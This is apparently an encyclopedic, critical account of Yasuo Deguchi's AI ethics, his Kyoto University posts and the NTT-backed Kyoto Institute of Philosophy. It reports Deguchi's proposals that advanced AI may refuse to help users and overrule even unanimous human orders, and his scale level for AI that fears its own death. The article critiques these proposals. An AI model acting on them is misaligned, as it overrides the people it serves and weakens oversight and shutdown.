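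Hitachi has had a laboratory at Kyoto University since 2016. Deguchi lectured to the company's researchers on the history of precise measurement in December 2017, and in 2020 he published two papers with some of them on modelling decisions that involve both self-interest and social norms. He later launched the Smart-WE project with the laboratory to study how digital technology can improve communities as well as individual lives. The project has research grants running to 2026 and 2028, and Deguchi leads its group on AI persons.

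His talks turned to AI over the same years. He spoke about sex robots in Hong Kong in 2019, gave "Toward an Asian AI Ethics" at a Hitachi symposium in February 2021, and argued against the "master-slave model" of robots at a robotics workshop in July 2022. A year later he published *AI親友論*. According to Kyoto University's English description, the book offers an alternative to the expectations that AI will dominate people or that people will enslave AI, and discusses how the two could become best friends.

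### E-persons

Deguchi uses "e-person" (e-ひと) for an AI or robot that behaves as if it had a personality. He leaves open whether anyone can build one. He regards personhood as a loose cluster of features, including intelligence, emotion, a body and morality, and says that no single definition is correct. In 2024 he set out a scale of AI systems, using a health app as the example for the lower levels:

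| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Run automatically |
| 0.1 | Work by itself towards fixed goals, such as a balanced diet for the sake of health |
| 0.2 | Change the means, for instance from diet to exercise |
| 0.3 | Change the final goal too, put society before the user, and refuse to help |
| 0.4 | Act as a moral agent |
| 0.5 | Fear its own death |

Only the last two levels are e-persons, and he treats 0.4 as a partial case. A full e-person would have the same rights and duties as a human, including the rights to own property and to vote.

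A machine that can do only good does not reach level 0.4. Deguchi calls it a "moral vending machine", because its designers deserve the credit for its good behaviour. A moral agent sometimes wants to do wrong but resists because it is wrong. An AI that picks up racism from its training data doesn't qualify either, because it has no inner conflict. Deguchi calls it a faulty vending machine.

In 2023, Deguchi concludes that building a moral agent would require giving it inclinations contrary to morality. This goes too far. A woman who has never felt an urge to torture is no less moral for that, and what seems to matter is that she could do wrong and understands why she shouldn't. This is important for AI because a system that knows how to deceive people is much less worrying than one with a built-in urge to do it. Deguchi does ask whether anyone needs to build a machine with immoral inclinations,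 and he answers that people would need one only if they wanted AI as a true partner on equal terms.

### Against AI as a slave

Deguchi's main opponent is Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who argued in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010) that people own robots and set their goals. According to Deguchi, she fears that people will escape responsibility if they treat robots as moral agents, and will neglect one another if they treat robots as objects of moral concern. He also discusses a milder version of her view by Mois Navon, who wants owners to treat robots with dignity but not as companions.

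Deguchi rejects both of these because one side serves the other's interests and gets nothing in return. He compares this to a dictatorship and prefers a "we" with an empty centre, in which no one member's interests are served by all the others. He calls the members "co-adventurers" because any action can fail and they share the risk. For the same reason, he rejects making AI the master and people its slaves.

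Bryson's side can reasonably reply that one-sided service wrongs only someone with interests of their own, which is why we don't think we wrong a dishwasher by using it. In 2026 Deguchi himself said that current AI has no consciousness, pain or emotions. His case for treating it as a fellow therefore rests on its membership of the "we", which again depends on step 3.

He arranges the members like the rings of a tree and doesn't claim that they are all equal. He says that it would be unethical to treat a stone like a human being. Human beings are in the innermost ring because they have moral awareness and will, and an AI that acquired these would join them. Current AI is in the outermost ring with stones and other artefacts. Everything in this ring has one right, which is not to be thrown away without a particular reason.

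### The "WE-standard"

In two talks in early 2023, Deguchi proposed a "WE-standard" for the ethics of AI and robots. It is probably the same as the "softening standard" in his January 2023 slides, under which AI must not make the "we" of people and machines more exclusive or more oppressive.

Deguchi contrasts his standard with one he draws from Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher of technology, which protects each individual's freedom to shape her own values. For example, an app that counts calories from photographs of meals may gradually lead its user to see dinner with friends as calorie intake. By Verbeek's standard, this is wrong if it happens without her noticing. Deguchi's standard permits such nudges if they don't make the "we" more exclusive or oppressive.

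The standard requires people to give up the right to discard their possessions at will. By 2026 Deguchi was saying that owners should become temporary keepers with a duty to reuse or recycle what they no longer need. In 2023 he accepted the release of a better product as a good reason for disposal, which would let a company retire any AI model once it had a new one. But his 2026 examples are items beyond repair or harmful to keep using.

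Machines would have to refuse more orders than under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to obey people unless this would harm someone. Deguchi wants an e-person to be able to refuse any order that would make the "we" more exclusive or oppressive, even if all the human members are happy with the order. But a machine can overrule a unanimous group only if someone has decided what counts as oppressive. Deguchi says that current AI has no moral awareness, so for now its developers, who have their own interests, would decide this.

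### Loss of control, safety and regulation

Deguchi treats loss of control mostly as a moral question. In 2024 he compared the fear of powerful AI to a master's fear of a slave revolt, though he added that people may also be afraid because they know they are unprepared. He thinks people would owe an AI person a good upbringing, just as they owe one to children who will one day be stronger than their parents, and that they should not create an AI person until they can provide it. He says people have a right to have children but not to make artefacts they cannot control.

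This strict rule conflicts with his own claim that nobody can fully control anything an action depends on. Taken literally, the two together would rule out making even bicycles. He doesn't specify how much control is enough, though he needs to.

In 2026 Deguchi called AI an "Oops-it's-here technology", meaning that it improves faster and further than its developers expect, and society has to accept it after the fact and improvise. He asks for AI designed to stop users from using it to promote dictatorship or social inequality. He also says it must not brainwash people, control them or make them dependent. In his view, an AI that breaks such rules loses its right not to be thrown away, and people may stop using it or destroy it. He considers this a punishment that works without giving the machine any capacity for pain.

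The punishment works only if people can still switch the machine off. Deguchi says in the same slides that protecting rights by force takes a power that offenders can neither match nor influence. He also expects AI to surpass human intelligence, but he does not explain how people would keep such an advantage over it. He would use force only when gentler methods fail. He recommends "mutual grooming", meaning shared meals, singing and friendly talk that calm people before they harm anyone, much as grooming calms macaques. He suggests that AI could encourage it.

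In his slides from 2023, 2024 and 2026, Deguchi does not propose a law, a licensing scheme or a safety test for AI, or discuss technical ways of controlling it. The omission is surprising in the 2026 slides, which he prepared for a ministry. His most practical advice there is about existing products. He objects to short-video feeds that make people short-sighted, to AI that leads users to suicide after a setback, and to AI that absorbs its users until they lose interest in other people. He suggests that a better system would sometimes tell the user to ask a person instead.

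### "Human unemployment"

Deguchi's main concern in 2026 is what he calls "human unemployment". He means that people may lose their self-esteem, as well as their jobs, once they are no longer the most intelligent beings on earth. He blames a tradition going back to Aristotle that bases human worth on what people can do.

He would base it on incapability instead. Without an "I", the system that performs an action would be a "you" or a "they", so every "we" needs an "I", however clever the other members are. This is true because of what "we" means, but people who feel useless usually want to be needed for more than that.

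The other answer draws on his early work on measurements of the speed of light. Each method has an error that can't be detected with that method alone, so physicists average the results of as many methods as possible, and the errors tend to cancel out. Deguchi thinks that human beings and AI also have hidden biases. He suggests that people are too attached to their own perspective and that current AI may average things too much. Each needs the other to expose its errors, so people will always have intellectual work to do, however intelligent AI becomes.

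The comparison with physics supports a weaker conclusion. Averaging helps when the errors are independent and similar in size. If a person's estimate is 10 too high and an AI's is 1 too low, the average is 4.5 too high, which is worse than the AI's estimate alone. Two AI systems of different designs could also check each other without human help. Deguchi recognizes that the errors have to be independent. He warns that an AI too much like us would share our biases, so he rejects the idea, which he attributes to Alan Turing, that a computer counts as AI when people cannot tell it from a human.

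## University leadership and the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy

Deguchi worked on problems from outside philosophy long before he prepared slides on AI for a ministry. On 7 September 2008 he gave a talk called "A Manifesto for Applied Philosophy" at the founding meeting of 応用哲学会, Japan's association for applied philosophy. Kyoto University lists him as the association's secretary-general from that month and its president from June 2014. It lists both posts as current, so at least one listing is probably out of date.

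Applied philosophy takes up questions that arise in fields such as medicine, engineering and politics. In a 2011 introduction to the subject that he edited with Kazuhisa Todayama, Deguchi wrote about the "hierarchy of evidence", the ranking that usually puts randomised trials above other kinds of medical study. He also worked with social psychologists on their methods. In September 2012 he gave a talk titled "How to 'De-individualize' Social Psychology?" at a workshop on methodological individualism, the view that social events should be explained by what individuals think and do. He gave it six years before his first talks on Self-as-We, which suggests that his doubts about the individual came partly from the philosophy of science.

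### Posts at Kyoto University

From 2017 Deguchi also helped to run his university. Kyoto University gives these dates for his main posts:

| Dates | Post | Work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 – September 2022 | Executive aide (理事補) | Assisting a member of the executive board |
| October 2018 – September 2022 | Chair of a subcommittee on the future of the humanities and social sciences | Bringing these subjects to a wider public |
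| April 2022 – March 2024 | Vice-dean of Letters | Assisting the dean and sitting on planning, evaluation and publicity committees |
| April 2024 – March 2026 | Dean of Letters | Heading the graduate school and the undergraduate faculty |

In July 2023 NTT called Deguchi "Vice Provost", a title missing from these records. Kyoto introduced a provost in 2017, and according to Kyoto University's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), the president chooses the provost from the executive board to improve coordination across the university. Under the university's rules of that year, vice provosts are executive aides whom the provost picks as assistants. They help with long-term plans and reorganisation, and they sit on a strategy council that the provost chairs. The council has dealt with matters such as gender equality and academics' paperwork. Deguchi also served on a subcommittee that considered more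 flexible tuition fees.

In April 2021 Kyoto University had seventeen aides, three of them vice provosts. Deguchi was almost certainly a vice provost, because he was one of three aides who worked on strategy coordination. Kyoto University's page for the Smart-WE project also gives him that title. But his term as an aide ended on 30 September 2022, ten months before NTT's announcement, and the only vice provost in Kyoto University's *Facts and Figures 2024* (2024) is a colleague who became an aide on 1 October 2022. NTT was therefore probably using an old title, though Deguchi was still on the strategy council and was vice-dean at the time.

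As dean, he joined the university's management council, which advises on finances and administration. In July 2024, fifteen of the council's twenty-two members came from outside the university.

### Lectures during the pandemic

A university unit with a similar name to the humanities subcommittee ran *立ち止まって、考える* ("Stop and Think"), an online series about the pandemic. The series began in April 2020 with conversations between Deguchi and colleagues, the first with the historian Tatsushi Fujihara. Free lectures by Kyoto academics followed that summer, and a second round began in February 2021.

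By then the lectures had 320,000 plays, according to an *AERA* magazine headline listed by Kyoto University. That figure includes repeat and partial views, but even at ten plays per person, the audience would have been 32,000, more than any lecture hall holds. The pandemic also brought Deguchi's own ideas to a wider public. In October 2020 the *Asahi Shimbun* published an interview in which he described a society based on what people cannot do.

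### Military research

Research is "dual-use" when it has both civilian and military applications. Navigation software, for example, can guide a drone carrying parcels or explosives. Such research is a sensitive subject in Japanese universities. In 2017 the Science Council of Japan reaffirmed its 1950 and 1967 statements against research for war.

From June 2018 to March 2023, Deguchi led a government-funded project on the philosophy of military research. In August 2022 he and Hirotsugu Ohba published a book from it, *軍事研究を哲学する* ("Philosophising about Military Research"). The title of Deguchi's chapter, "From Dual Use to Mixed Use", suggests that civilian and military uses are hard to separate. If they are, a university cannot avoid military research by banning certain topics. It would have to ask who is paying and who will control the results, and even then an army could use whatever the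 researchers published.

This would explain why he turned to the question of how to control the military itself. In September 2023 he gave a talk titled "Beyond Civil-military Division: A New Model of Democratic Control of the Military". A year earlier, the *Kyoto Shimbun* had reported his concern that military research might lead to a "dystopia" of government surveillance, so he was not simply defending such research. Ohba now leads a further project on how citizens judge dual-use dilemmas, which is due to run until 2028 and which Kyoto lists among Deguchi's grants.

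### The Kyoto Institute of Philosophy

Deguchi's largest project outside the university is the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy. NTT (2023) announced it on 18 July 2023. The company and Deguchi were the only founding members. Deguchi became director, and his co-authors Garfield and Priest became associate directors. Both members of the first board of directors, Seiji Ikuta and Kumiko Omori, were from NTT. Jun Sawada, NTT's chairman, later joined Deguchi as co-head.

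The institute's goal is a "multilayered society of values", in which diverse values coexist. Its supporters use this phrase in two senses. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Kyoto Institute of Philosophy established by NTT* (2023) uses it for the coexistence of Western and East Asian values, against a background of division after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Japan News' *International conference on Philosophy for Age of AI to be held* (2024) describes a society "not solely devoted to the economy or technology". This second sense concerns what any one culture cares about rather than differences between cultures, so a country could achieve the first without the second if it welcomed every foreign tradition but still judged each policy by economic growth.

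The institute also wants to propose global standards that companies can use as guidelines. This is hard to reconcile with diversity, because a standard has to exclude something or companies could ignore it. Markus Gabriel, the German philosopher who is the institute's senior global adviser, offers one way to reconcile the two. He defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. He and Deguchi have published a book that presents this view alongside the WE-turn, Deguchi's proposal to move action, responsibility and freedom from "I" to "we". A realist can say that a few moral truths, such as the wrongness of slavery, bind everyone and that values may vary within those limits. The institute would then have to decide which truths these are, the question on which cultures are most likely to disagree.

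The Kyoto Institute of Philosophy held its first Kyoto Conference on 23 and 24 September 2025. About 600 people took part, including philosophers, business leaders, religious representatives and officials, according to *The 1st Kyoto Conference 2025*, an account by Congrès Inc., the company that ran the event. Besides attending lectures and panels, participants held discussions of about forty minutes at tables of about ten, each with its own simultaneous interpretation. In his keynote, Deguchi said that the institute's mission included putting its values into practice as well as proposing them. NTT had also planned a "Kyoto Declaration", but Congrès's account does not mention one.

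In June 2025 the institute signed a partnership agreement with Kyoto University. It covers training, interdisciplinary research, international networks and public events, according to *Humanities for a Multilayered Society of Values* (2025), the university's announcement of their first joint seminar. The main speaker at the seminar that November was L.A. Paul of Yale, who is known for her work on "transformative experiences", such as becoming a parent, which can change people so much that they cannot judge beforehand whether they will be glad of it. The university's Institute for the Future of Human Society was one of the hosts (IFOHS, 2025).

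On 2 February 2026 Deguchi opened a symposium in Tokyo on philosophy and technology. In the programme, the University of Tokyo's *Philosophy and Technology on the Horizon of Hope* (2026), the organisers say they want to imagine a society that does not judge people only by their abilities. The speakers included the philosopher Yuk Hui, an official from Japan's main business federation and two people from OryLab, which makes a small remote-controlled robot called OriHime. Someone who cannot leave her bed can use the robot to serve customers in a café. This illustrates Deguchi's point that people act with the help of others and of things, though she would probably still consider the work her own.

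Deguchi was the keynote speaker at an education forum in Kyoto on 31 May 2026, where his topic was how to live in an age of superintelligent AI. By then he had left his professorship in Letters for a specially appointed one at Kyoto University's Institute for the Future of Human Society. He was still co-head of the Kyoto Institute of Philosophy.

### A "paraconsistent world"

When NTT announced the institute, it said the research would be about the benefit of "a paraconsistent world with diverse values in society". The word "paraconsistent" comes from the kind of logic that Deguchi and Priest use to interpret Buddhist texts. JST explains the phrase as values that coexist "in a way that allows for contradictions". Neither NTT nor JST mentions a formal system.

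The phrase does not work as a technical term. A logic can be paraconsistent because it has rules about what follows from what, but a society is not a set of such rules. Conflicting values also do not make a contradiction true. If one doctor thinks that a patient should decide about an operation alone and another disagrees, both beliefs can be described in classical logic without contradiction.

A contradiction arises only if someone puts both opinions into a single set of rules. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski designed one of the first paraconsistent logics, in 1948, for a similar situation. He counted a statement as accepted in a discussion if at least one participant could hold it. A and not-A can then each be accepted separately, but the combined statement "A and not-A" cannot, because no single participant can consistently hold both.

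This fits a society of diverse values better than Priest's logic LP, in which the two opinions would imply their conjunction. Deguchi, Garfield and Priest rejected Tillemans's attempt to block that inference, but they were discussing what a single Buddhist thinker might assert. There is an obvious reason not to join the two opinions when different people hold them.

Neither logic would determine what the hospital should do. If its guidelines state both that the patient decides alone and that she does not, a paraconsistent logic blocks the inference that the staff may do whatever they like, but they still need to know whose signature to get. "Paraconsistent" is therefore an analogy here. It expresses the hope that people can live together despite deep disagreement, but the formal results give no reason to think that they can.

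### Company backing

NTT had a commercial interest in the institute. In the founding announcement, its president, Akira Shimada, linked the institute to IOWN, NTT's plan for faster optical networks. He said that NTT and Kyoto University intended to propose "a set of values to guide technology policy". NTT would be subject to any such policy and would profit more from some versions than from others.

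Other companies, Japanese and foreign, have since joined as supporting members, according to Congrès Inc. Americans can also give through a donation page, *Kyoto Institute of Philosophy*, which lists a Robert Thomson as a donor. News Corp's chief executive, who was expected to speak at the 2025 conference, has the same name, but the page does not identify the donor further. NTT did not state in its announcement how much it would pay.

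The backing gives Deguchi an audience of company chairmen, which few philosophers have. Chairmen can change products, and most don't read philosophy journals. A conference with an interpreter at every table would also be hard to pay for from an ordinary research grant. Deguchi argues for the institute by saying that philosophers propose values to people and society, so philosophy "must once again face society and engage it". This is a good reason to talk to companies, but it doesn't show that companies should fund the discussions.

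The institute may avoid conclusions its members would dislike, even if sponsors don't censor anyone. If sponsors help choose the topics, a conference can hold many sessions on how people and technology should coexist without holding any on whether a particular product should exist. Press coverage may not make up for this, because the president of the Yomiuri group, which publishes The Japan News, was also due to attend the conference the newspaper was covering.

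The institute's legal structure gives some protection. It is a general incorporated association, and in Japan each member of such a body has one vote unless its articles provide otherwise. With two founding members, NTT and Deguchi, neither could outvote the other. The agreement with Kyoto University is less reassuring as an outside check, because when it was signed Deguchi was co-head of the institute and also a dean and management council member at the university. The university did not say in its announcement whether he took part in its decision.

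Some evidence also suggests that NTT did not dictate the institute's goal. The phrase "multilayered society of values" was already in the title of a project that Deguchi began in April 2022 with public money from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. However, NTT and Kyoto University had been working together since November 2019 on a world view to go with IOWN, so the company may have influenced his thinking before then. A better test will be whether the institute ever publishes a recommendation that would cost one of its members money. It could start by asking whether anyone should sell digital copies of people, which NTT has a project to make.
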